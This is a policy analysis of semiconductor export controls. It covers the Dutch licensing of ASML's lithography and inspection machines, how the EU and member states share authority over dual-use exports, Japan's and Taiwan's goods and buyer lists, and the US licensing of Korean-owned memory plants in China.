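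In their book *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, Baazil and Koc (2025), journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg, describe a broken "gentlemen's agreement". According to the summary of their account in Tom's Hardware's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, ASML was to deliver only the limited number of machines it already owed to customers, but it sold more, and Rutte rebuked Wennink for it. ASML denies in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) that it "consciously and willingly" broke an agreement with any government. In *ASML deserved better* (2025), Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, also calls the story thinly sourced.

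The journalists say they spoke to more than a hundred people and always had several sources for important revelations, but most of those sources are anonymous. A former American official told Dylan, more cautiously, that the commitment was "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". That account would fit equally well if the company ignored a limit, if the Dutch government never passed the limit on, or if the American government mistakenly thought it had secured a promise. The Dutch government revoked licences for two of the newer models in January 2024, and the public still cannot check the shipments against the terms of the understanding.

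## Dutch licensing of ASML's machines and the authority of the European Union

The terms the Netherlands accepted in January 2023 are still secret, but the resulting controls are public because Dutch trade ministers must publish them in the official gazette, the Staatscourant. The controls require a licence for exports from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the European Union. Ministers have extended the list of controlled machines twice, and the EU took over part of it in November 2025. The table shows the controls after that change.

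| Equipment | Technical test | Licence required since | Where it is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Wavelength below 193 nm | Before 2019 | EU list |
| Immersion scanners, NXT:2000i and later | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | 1 September 2023 | EU list (Dutch list until November 2025) |
| Immersion scanners, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 | Dutch list |
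| Advanced inspection and measuring machines | Finds defects of 21 nm or less, or measures overlay to within 0.5 nm | 1 April 2025 | Dutch list |

### Separating the best immersion scanners from the rest

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the only licence it received expired unused in 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied this.

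The order of September 2023 covered the next most advanced machines. Its text, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence for scanners with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and have an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

The first test uses the Wassenaar formula but lowers its constant from 0.35 to 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure. The result for ASML's immersion scanners falls from about 50 nanometres to about 36. A dry scanner, which works without water, cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so its result cannot be lower than 48 nanometres. The ministry's change brought modern immersion machines under control but not dry ones.

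The overlay test then separates the newer immersion machines from the older ones. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, where the lines from one exposure have to fall between the lines from the one before. An error of a nanometre or two changes the gaps between them and can ruin the chip. The 1.50-nanometre limit covered the NXT:2000i and its successors but did not cover older models. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML wrote that customers making mainly older generations of chips "are well served with less advanced immersion lithography tools".

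The order also covered three types of machine for growing or depositing films, including one for the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported that this affected ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines. The order also covered pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks.

The ministry gave security as its reason. In its explanatory note, it argues that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons systems, including weapons of mass destruction, so officials need to check the buyer and the intended use before a machine is exported. It expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

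In her letter of March 2023, Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that officials would also weigh each licence application against the aim of preserving Dutch technological leadership. The order itself does not mention this aim. Leadership in a technology can be a security interest, but a national control must be justified on grounds of public security or human rights. A company could therefore probably challenge a refusal based only on commercial advantage.

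### The licence revoked at the end of 2023

Under a licence requirement, officials decide whether to allow an export and can later withdraw their permission. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of the company's permission to keep delivering restricted scanners to China until the end of 2023. The withdrawal covered the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i and affected "a small number of customers in China". These machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024), which also cites a Bloomberg report that Washington had pressed for the withdrawal.

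The order allows the minister to withdraw a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke the licence's conditions, or if foreign and security policy requires it. Nobody has said publicly which ground applied. When a member of parliament asked, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, by then trade minister, replied that the cabinet did not discuss individual licences. His answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), neither confirm nor deny an American request. He disclosed that the government had granted a few licences for exports to China, each able to cover several shipments.

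The licence was about to expire, so revoking it can have stopped only the last deliveries, and ASML expected no material effect on its results for the year. But Chinese buyers now had reason to worry that a Dutch licence might be revoked before the machine arrived.

### Taking back the 1970i and 1980i

The 2023 order rested on the assumption that the older immersion scanners were mainly useful for older chips. SMIC's success with multi-patterning undermined that assumption, and in October 2023 the United States claimed authority over the NXT:1970i and 1980i through its zero de minimis threshold. ASML then applied to the Dutch government for licences to export its newer scanners, and to the US government for the older ones if they were going to certain advanced plants. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes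 export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

The Netherlands replaced the American rule with its own control on 7 September 2024. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), adds scanners with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. It took effect one day after publication.

Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, presented the change as a Dutch decision. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," she said in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). She said technological advances had made exporting these machines riskier, which is plausible, since SMIC's chips had shown what such scanners could do. But the 2.40-nanometre limit was Washington's figure, and Reuters found that the Dutch text had adopted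 American wording. The ministry may well have reached the same view of the risk without American pressure, but it is much less likely to have arrived at the same number.

The Netherlands regained the power to decide each case. Dutch officials can approve a sale that BIS would have refused, without having to explain the decision to an American agency or wait for it to act. In late 2025, the House Select Committee found that restrictions on the older models applied only to particular Chinese companies, which suggests that the Dutch government has continued to license many sales. Its discretion is limited, however, because the American rule would apply again if the Netherlands dropped its own control.

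ASML's main gain was a single licensing authority for all its scanners. ASML (2024) called the amendment a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. The Dutch control is formally wider than the one it replaced, because it applies to every destination outside the EU and not only to advanced Chinese plants, but the ministry expected only nine additional applications at first and five a year afterwards.

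Reuters reports that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects Chinese chipmakers to reach 3 nanometres eventually with the older DUV machines, but with so few usable chips that production would make no economic sense. That matters less to a government that will pay for chips at a loss, and the military uses cited in the Dutch orders may not require many chips.

### Inspection machines, upgrades and software

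Multi-patterning also increases a fab's need for measurement. To align exposures within about two nanometres, engineers have to measure misalignment much more finely than that. When most chips on a wafer fail, they also have to find out why. In January 2025 Klever announced that machines for this work would need licences from 1 April.

Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) defines two groups of semiconductor equipment. The first covers inspection systems that use short-wavelength light or certain electron beams to find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers at least 300 millimetres across. The second covers systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres and either fit inside the machine that coats and develops the wafer, so that a fab can check wafers without taking them off the line, or can switch wavelength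 and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds.

The Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), a press release, describes the extension as covering "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". The list in the gazette is longer than that suggests. It adds seven types of deposition machine, two types of cleaning machine, and software that corrects the patterns on DUV masks before a fab uses them. It also covers any equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion scanner by 1 per cent or more. Multi-patterning requires many extra hours of scanner time, so even a small gain in speed is useful, and without this entry a Chinese fab could have improved the machines it already owned. The ministry's description is fairer if applied to companies, since only a handful of Dutch firms export any of this equipment.

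The official reason was again that Dutch machines, combined with technology from other countries, could help produce chips for military use. The timing suggests a second reason, since BIS had exempted the Netherlands from its new equipment rule six weeks earlier and analysts expected further Dutch controls in return. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* presented the move as another transfer of licensing from Washington to The Hague. According to ThePrint, ASML said the Dutch move had no impact beyond what it had already allowed for after the American announcement.

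The United States kept pressing the Netherlands after the Dutch matched its control list. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that allies were still undermining American controls through backfill and threatened unilateral action. He did not name a specific gap, but Van Gerven (2025), in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, suggests that he may have meant the repair of machines in China, which the Dutch reportedly still allowed.

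### Who decides under EU law

Export controls involve both trade policy, which is the EU's responsibility, and national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, is based on the treaty article on trade and applies directly in all 27 countries, but it leaves the most sensitive decisions to national governments.

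The regulation's first annex is a common list of dual-use items. Every member state must require a licence before anything on it leaves the EU. The European Commission updates the list, normally once a year, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have two months to object. For most of its history the list simply reproduced what Wassenaar and the other control regimes had agreed.

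All the Dutch orders on chipmaking equipment rest on Article 9, which allows national additions to the common list. The government has to notify the Commission and the other member states, but it does not need their consent.

Article 10 lets other member states use such a list. Suppose a German chipmaker wants to sell a used NXT:1980i to a buyer in China. The Dutch order does not apply, because it covers only exports from the Netherlands. But Germany can require a licence based on the Dutch list by informing the company that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Article 10 applies case by case rather than automatically extending Dutch controls to the rest of the EU, so German officials have to learn of the sale in time.

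Article 10 also depends on the Commission, which must first publish the national lists. It first did so on 20 October 2023 (ESU, 2023), seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports an updated version from July 2026. Schreinemacher had warned in March 2023 that no country had yet used the article, and that many would see little reason to because few had such equipment.

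Whichever list an item is on, authorities in the member states issue the export licence, and the Commission cannot grant, refuse or revoke it. ASML applies to Dutch customs, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision. In Belgium the authority is regional, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites separate Flemish and Walloon decrees on dual-use exports.

### The White Paper and the items blocked at Wassenaar

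This system worked tolerably while the regimes kept the common list up to date. After Russia began vetoing additions at Wassenaar, member states turned to Article 9. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven that have adopted national lists for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. The lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company with factories in several countries may need a licence for a product in one but not another.

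The Commission responded in January 2024 with a White Paper on export controls, a set of proposals for discussion that changed no law. It proposed that the EU add to its common list the items that Wassenaar would have adopted if a few of its members had not blocked them. It also called for a forum where senior officials could coordinate export control policy, for governments to consult each other before adopting new national lists, and for an earlier review of the regulation. It did not propose issuing licences itself.

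The regulation lets the Commission update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the control regimes. This raised a legal difficulty for the main proposal, because a vetoed proposal is not an agreed Wassenaar control. To resolve this, the governments unanimously endorsed new control commitments of their own under the Wassenaar Arrangement on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar. The Commission added these to the list in an update adopted on 8 September, which took effect on 15 November after the two months for objections. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls the new entries a "500-series" of EU-only controls, after their numbering.

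Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) removes items from the Dutch list, including the NXT:2000i and later scanners and the pellicles and deposition equipment from the first Dutch order. It also withdraws a second national list, because EU controls already covered everything on it. Dutch customs converted the existing licences without asking companies to reapply.

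Little changed for ASML in practice, since the same officials decide on licences for the same machines. But the Netherlands gave up some freedom, because only the EU can take the newer scanners off the common list. A future Dutch government could still approve every application, but it could no longer abolish the licence requirement for these scanners by ministerial order.

The 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch list, along with the additions of April 2025. Another EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists new chipmaking entries that include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. Some of these overlap with the Dutch additions of 2025. AEB does not mention the older immersion scanners, so the machines that Washington and The Hague argue about most apparently remain under Dutch rather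 than EU controls.

### The case for and against central authority

In 2022 Schreinemacher wanted to keep the EU out of the talks with Washington because she feared the EU would bargain away DUV technology. By November 2026 the Dutch position had shifted. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act and that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels.

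The obvious argument for giving the EU more authority is that it has more bargaining power. The United States can threaten one small ally with tariffs or the loss of an exemption, whereas the EU negotiates on trade for 27 countries and can threaten tariffs of its own. But Schreinemacher's worry still applies. ASML is the EU's strongest source of leverage in a dispute about chips. The Netherlands would have less control over the aims of the talks, and an EU negotiator might offer stricter controls on ASML's machines in return for lower tariffs on German cars.

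The other main argument concerns retaliation. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of CSIS warn that the lack of a central European licensing authority could increase the risk for individual countries such as the Netherlands, whose manufacturers rely on Chinese materials. China's response to a collective EU decision in July 2026 gives some idea of how it might respond if the EU made licensing decisions together. After the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, China banned exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations. These are in eight countries, with three each in Germany and France and one in the Netherlands, according to the annex to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026).

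Acting together kept China's retaliation from falling entirely on one country, though it did not prevent it. But restrictions on ASML, unlike sanctions on Russia, are not a common European cause. Bulgaria and Lithuania, which each had a company on China's list, might object to suffering retaliation for controls on machines they do not make. China could also ignore the formal division of powers and keep punishing the Dutch, since the scanners come from the Netherlands.

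Supporters of national control point first to the EU treaties, which reserve national security to the member states. They can also argue that national governments hold the information a licensing decision may depend on, such as secret intelligence about a Chinese buyer, ASML's confidential sales data, or a private exchange with Washington. A government that will not tell its own parliament why it revoked a licence is unlikely to tell the other 26 member states.

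National governments can also move faster than the EU. The Netherlands controlled the NXT:2000i more than two years before the EU did. In September 2024 it gave buyers one day's notice, whereas an EU update is open to objections for two months, during which Chinese fabs can stockpile. But the Dutch announced their first order two months before it took effect and their third almost eleven weeks before, to give companies time to prepare.

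The case for EU authority is strongest on control lists and retaliation, and neither requires Brussels to issue licences. A common list closes the gap in controls that could allow a used scanner to be exported from Germany. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to respond to economic pressure on one member state with trade measures by all, if enough governments agree. The case for national control is stronger for individual licensing decisions, where secrecy and speed matter most. However, even with a common list, one member state can approve a sale after another has refused to license the same kind of machine for the same Chinese buyer.

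## Controls on goods and controls on buyers: Japan and Taiwan

Japan, like the Netherlands, controls chipmaking equipment mainly by what each machine can do. Taiwan also has a list of controlled goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. An exporter can check a machine against a goods list without knowing much about the customer, but an unlisted machine will pass the check even if it is going to a plant that concerns officials. A buyer list can stop that sale, but only if officials have already identified the company.

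### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan's export controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 lets the government require a licence for goods that could threaten international peace and security, and Article 25 does the same for technology. Cabinet orders, rather than the act itself, list the controlled items, and ministerial orders give their specifications, according to *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI writes the specifications and issues the licences.

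METI introduced the new equipment controls in May 2023 by amending a ministerial order, which needed no vote in parliament. The controls took effect on 23 July. METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), divides the 23 types of equipment by production step. The examples in the table come from *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells export-control software.

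| Production step | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines for cobalt, ruthenium and selective tungsten films; atomic layer deposition |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coater-developers for EUV; EUV pellicles |
| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional transistors and for deep, narrow holes |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Heat treatment | 1 | Machines that remove voids from thin films |
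| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The controls also cover software for running these machines and the technology for designing or making them. A Japanese engineer therefore needs a licence to send a Chinese company the drawings for a listed machine, even if no machine leaves Japan.

Japanese exporters preferred this approach to the American one. CISTEC, an export-control association set up after the Toshiba affair, praised METI for naming the machines instead of making companies investigate what each customer would produce. But CISTEC's *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023) also pointed out that some of the listed machines could make older chips. Even the "advanced" chips METI had in mind used technology five or six years old, and the equipment for making them was already on sale around the world without licences. CISTEC asked the government to explain what had changed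 to make this equipment dangerous.

### Every destination, with easier licences for 42

The Japanese rule applies to exports to every country, including the United States. "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures," said Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister. METI described the list as a supplement to Wassenaar's, and covering all destinations made it easier to present the rule that way. The broad coverage also gave China less to protest about and prevented exporters from avoiding the licence requirement by shipping through a third country.

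Japanese exporters need individual permission to ship listed equipment to China, but can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Hamamoto explains that the 42 are the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Screen, for example, could send a series of listed cleaning machines to TSMC under one bulk licence, but would have to apply separately to sell one to SMIC.

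CISTEC found the official explanation too vague. It argued that Wassenaar was designed to prevent destabilising arms build-ups and keep weapons from terrorists, whereas the new controls were a response to powerful states that use force to change the international order. CISTEC's account of the rule is more convincing than Nishimura's, since METI had placed China among the roughly 160 destinations that required individual licences.

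### Additions to the goods list

METI has expanded the list several times. In September 2024 it added quantum computers, scanning electron microscopes for chips and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. It also revised the thresholds for seven of the original 23 types, citing allied controls and the need for a level playing field, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024). Hamamoto reports that the items added in May 2025 included machines for writing masks and for nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it with light.

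In February 2026 Japan closed a loophole in its controls on field-programmable chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase. The most capable of these chips already needed a licence, but manufacturers could sometimes avoid the requirement by building them into larger products. The new control covers modules and equipment that contain them. The government had proposed another set of amendments by 6 November 2026, but Hamamoto found that no change to the controlled items had taken effect since February.

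### What Japan's End User List does

CISTEC welcomed the goods list in 2023 but asked for a list of buyers as well. A chipmaking machine never becomes part of a weapon, so its manufacturer would have to find out where the customer's chips end up. Chinese data laws can prevent customers from sharing that information. A Japanese company that refuses a sale because the buyer is on an American list may face penalties in China. With a Japanese list, it could at least say it was following its own government's rules.

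METI has published an End User List since 2002, but until October 2025 it covered only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction and missiles. METI then added organisations of concern for conventional weapons, which brought the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions. METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) states that the list "is not an embargo list". An exporter must apply for a licence to sell to a listed organisation unless it is evident that the goods will not be used for weapons. An exporter could therefore probably sell office furniture to a listed company without a licence, but would find it harder to show that a precision machine tool was harmless.

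The American Entity List is stricter than METI's list, because a listing can require exporters to get a licence even for goods with an innocent use. The grounds for listing are also broader, since BIS can list a company for acting against American foreign policy interests, while METI can list one only over concerns about weapons.

In October 2025, METI also tightened its "catch-all" controls, which apply to goods that are not on any control list, after finding that Russia was using Japanese machine tools and electronic components to make weapons. The reform created a category of higher-risk goods, which the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) calls "core items". They include ordinary integrated circuits and some inspection equipment. Exporters must now check who will use these goods and for what purpose, even for destinations such as China, where they previously needed a licence only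 if METI notified them. Japan has therefore moved some way towards controlling buyers, but the test is still whether the goods could contribute to weapons, and use in making advanced chips does not automatically meet that test.

### The economic security law and strategic indispensability

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 is separate from the law behind the equipment controls. Its four parts let the government subsidise supplies of essential goods, including chips and chipmaking equipment; support research into important technologies; vet equipment before operators of power grids, telecoms networks and other infrastructure install it; and keep some sensitive patents secret by restricting inventors from filing them abroad. The patent restrictions are the closest the act comes to an export control. The act could help pay for Tokyo Electron's production in Japan, but the 1949 act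 determines whether the company may ship a machine to Shanghai.

Japanese policymakers connect the two laws through a pair of ideas that the governing Liberal Democratic Party set out in 2020. "Strategic autonomy" means depending less on other countries for essential goods. "Strategic indispensability" means having products and technologies that other countries cannot easily do without. In 2021 METI applied both ideas to chips. CSIS quotes METI's aim "to ensure Japan remains strategically essential and strategically independent".

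Japan's indispensability is a reason for restraint, because Japan loses its position if a rival learns to make the same products. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2026) describes a scheme that applies this reasoning to know-how. The scheme covers technologies in which Japan is indispensable or ahead, and which other countries want but would struggle to develop themselves. Companies must report certain transfers in advance so that officials can discuss the risks with them. METI's advisory council reasoned that the government can tighten controls on goods if it discovers a military use, but that technology is much harder to control once it has left Japan. In August 2026, METI widened the scheme to cover technology for gallium nitride substrates, the base material for some power and radio chips.

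The same idea is also a reason to keep selling to China. A supplier is indispensable only as long as customers depend on it, and a Chinese fab that can still buy Japanese machines has less reason to invest in a domestic replacement. Revenue from these sales also pays for research. CSIS puts China's share of Japan's equipment sales at around 50 per cent in the first three quarters of 2024.

Selling machines while withholding the knowledge of how to build them is consistent with both arguments. The arguments conflict over the most advanced machines, because selling them increases China's capacity and refusing to sell them encourages China to develop its own. The doctrine provides no way to decide how much of one risk to accept to avoid the other, so METI could use it to defend a much longer or much shorter control list.

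### Taiwan's lists of goods and buyers

Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and no member has formal diplomatic relations with it. It still follows the group's controls by modelling its dual-use list on the EU's. Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, exporters need permits for what the government calls strategic high-tech commodities.

Unlike Japan, Taiwan names China in its rules. It classes China as a "restricted region" along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. For China, however, the classification covers only 12 categories of wafer-processing equipment. CSIS describes Taiwan as a partial exception to its finding that no American ally applies chip controls to China as a whole.

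In June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added 601 names, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, to its list of restricted buyers. The total rose to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The agency published the list on 10 June without drawing attention to it and issued a statement five days later, after the press had noticed.

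The list follows American policy to some extent. The administration said that it drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, and BIS had restricted Huawei and SMIC years earlier. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that Taiwanese companies expected little immediate commercial effect because they had already reduced their business with the two firms. But no other ally had publicly restricted leading Chinese chip companies in this way when CSIS surveyed their laws that March.

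Taiwan also had its own reasons to act. In October 2024 analysts found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. According to press reports, the components came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered them from TSMC and passed them on. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation. Listing Huawei gave Taiwanese officials a basis for acting under Taiwanese law instead of leaving the matter to Washington. But a buyer list might not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Huawei was not TSMC's customer.

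The United States was still dissatisfied in 2026. In March, CISTEC (2026) reported strong American concern that chip-related goods were reaching China through Taiwan and Malaysia. In May, Taiwan still had no exemption from the American equipment rule.

### Keeping the newest processes in Taiwan

Taiwan protects its chip industry with investment and secrecy laws as well as export controls. It has restricted Taiwanese chip plants in mainland China since 2002, and later allowed companies to build more modern plants there only if the technology was at least one generation behind what they used at home. A 2022 amendment to the National Security Act increased the penalties for stealing "core" technologies, which include methods for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Some engineers who work on these technologies need permission to travel to China. Remote work is harder to control. A Taiwanese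 research institute found that the Chinese company Bitmain had used engineers in Taiwan to help design advanced AI chips.

Taiwan has also extended its investment review beyond China. In 2025 its parliament gave the government clearer powers to block large overseas investments that could harm national security or the economy. Officials later described an "N-2" standard, under which plants abroad should be two generations behind Taiwan's newest production. If Taiwan's newest process is 2 nanometres, a plant abroad could make 5-nanometre chips but not 3-nanometre ones.

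This standard serves Taiwan's own aims, because it also limits what TSMC can make in Arizona, where Washington wants more advanced production. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield" in 2021, meaning that the world's dependence on it helps deter a Chinese attack. A plant in Arizona poses little risk of leaking technology to China's army, but it could make Taiwan less essential to the United States.

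### An unlisted machine for a mixed plant

Suppose a Chinese company makes 28-nanometre chips for cars and 7-nanometre processors in the same building. It wants an inspection machine for the car-chip line, and the machine is too imprecise to need a licence for China under any country's goods list. Four manufacturers, each from a different country, sell such a machine. The table shows whether each seller would need a licence from its own government.

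| Seller's country | Buyer is on no list | Buyer is on that country's list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the seller knows about the 7-nanometre line | Yes |
| Japan | Usually not | Yes, unless the use is evidently harmless |
| Netherlands | Usually not | The country has no such list |
| Taiwan | Usually not | Accounts of the rule differ |

The American end-use control applies to the whole building, not just the line that needs the machine. The seller needs a licence even if the machine will only inspect car chips, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. This prevents the plant from ordering a machine for one line and moving it to the other, but it also blocks sales that would have helped make only car chips. If the 7-nanometre line were in a separate building, the same sale might not need a licence.

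In Japan the machine could count as a core item, which would require the seller to check the customer and the intended use. If the seller found no link to weapons, it could normally go ahead with the sale, even if it knew about the 7-nanometre processors. METI could still require a licence by notifying the seller of a concern.

Dutch law has similar catch-all controls for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, but they do not cover commercial processors. The Dutch government could add this type of machine to its national list. To stop a sale to one plant, however, it would then have to require a licence for exports of the machine to every country outside the EU.

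In Taiwan, whether the sale needs approval depends on the buyer. If SMIC owned the plant, the seller would apparently need approval, since Taipei Times (2025) reports that companies must get permission to ship "anything" to a listed buyer. But MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) describes the requirement as applying only to controlled items, which would exclude this machine. A Taiwanese manufacturer would also have to consider the American Footnote 5 rule, which covers many ordinary chipmaking machines sold to the companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List, including some SMIC subsidiaries. If the buyer were one of those companies, the manufacturer might need a US licence even if Taiwan allowed the sale.

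## Korean memory plants in China: exemptions, licences and subsidy conditions

Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea is mainly concerned with buying controlled machines, which Samsung and SK Hynix need for their plants in China. Korean toolmakers also sell to China and have no exemption from the American equipment rule of December 2024, but Seoul has focused mostly on the memory plants.

Samsung makes about 40 per cent of its NAND in Xi'an, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). Industry estimates have generally put the share of SK Hynix's DRAM made in Wuxi at around two-fifths. SK Hynix also makes NAND in Dalian, at a site it bought from Intel in a $9 billion deal agreed in 2020. Dalian is the only NAND plant of Solidigm, the California-based subsidiary that SK Hynix built from the business it bought.

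Memory makers compete largely on the cost of storing a given amount of data, which they lower by moving to a new generation of chips every year or two. A plant that cannot buy new machines can keep working for a while, but its costs will not fall as its rivals' do. The Xi'an plant now makes chips with about 200 layers and the Dalian plant makes chips with 192. Both exceed the 128-layer threshold in the October 2022 rules, so the plants need US government permission to obtain American machines.

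### From waiver to annual licence

Within days of issuing the October 2022 rules, BIS let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants for a year without separate licences. The exemption gave the companies time to negotiate, but they wanted a longer one because a chip plant takes years to plan and runs for decades.

BIS turned to its validated end user (VEU) programme, which it had created in 2007. A VEU is a named plant abroad that may receive specified American items under a general authorisation, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies approves the plants. Wuxi had been on the list since 2010 and Xi'an since 2013, but for narrower sets of items.

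In October 2023 BIS replaced those item lists with a much broader permission. The rule (Federal Register, 2023) let Xi'an receive everything under American jurisdiction that it needed to develop or produce NAND, and Wuxi everything it needed for DRAM, except equipment for EUV. It also exempted both plants from the end-use control on advanced fabs and from the limits on American personnel. The plants could use the items only for civilian purposes, but the permission had no end date. The rule did not change Dalian's separate entry on the list, which was still under the name Intel Semiconductor (Dalian).

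The exclusion of EUV mattered more for the DRAM plant in Wuxi than for the NAND plants, because the newest DRAM generations use EUV for some layers, while NAND production depends more on deposition and etching.

The Trump administration ended the arrangement on 29 August 2025. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" and pointed out that no American-owned fab in China had it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, particularly objected to loopholes that put American companies at a disadvantage. For memory chips, this argument is weaker than it sounds because Micron, the main American producer, has no wafer fab in China that could have used the exemption, although it competes worldwide with chips made in Xi'an and Wuxi.

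The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed all three Korean-owned plants from its validated end-user list, effective 31 December 2025. It intended to grant licences for running the existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), BIS estimated that suppliers would file 1,000 more licence applications a year. It put the extra work at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. This estimate covers filling in the form, but not losses from production lines standing idle while applicants wait for an answer. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the decision was "driven by selfishness".

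BIS gave the companies annual licences, so they did not have to apply for every machine separately. The licences let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to a set quantity. BIS issued the Dalian plant's licence for 2026 in December 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026).

| | VEU status of Xi'an and Wuxi, from October 2023 | Annual licences for 2026 |
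|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | One year |
| Quantity of equipment | No set limit | Limited |
| Machines for newer generations of chips | Allowed, except EUV | BIS policy is to refuse, with at least one reported exception |
| Machines for extra capacity | Allowed at the listed site | BIS policy is to refuse |

An annual licence keeps the plants open but lets Washington change the terms each year. In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating permission for the equipment it would need to keep its Dalian plant running in 2027.

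### Running, upgrading or expanding a plant

BIS's policy depends on distinguishing maintenance from upgrades and expansion. A company maintains a plant when it replaces worn parts and broken machines so that the plant can keep making the same chips. It upgrades the plant when it converts lines to a newer generation of chips, and expands it when it adds lines. Maintenance can be hard to tell from an upgrade when a manufacturer no longer sells the old model of a machine. A new etching machine, for example, may cut deeper and narrower holes than the plant's present chips need, and so be suitable for making the next generation.

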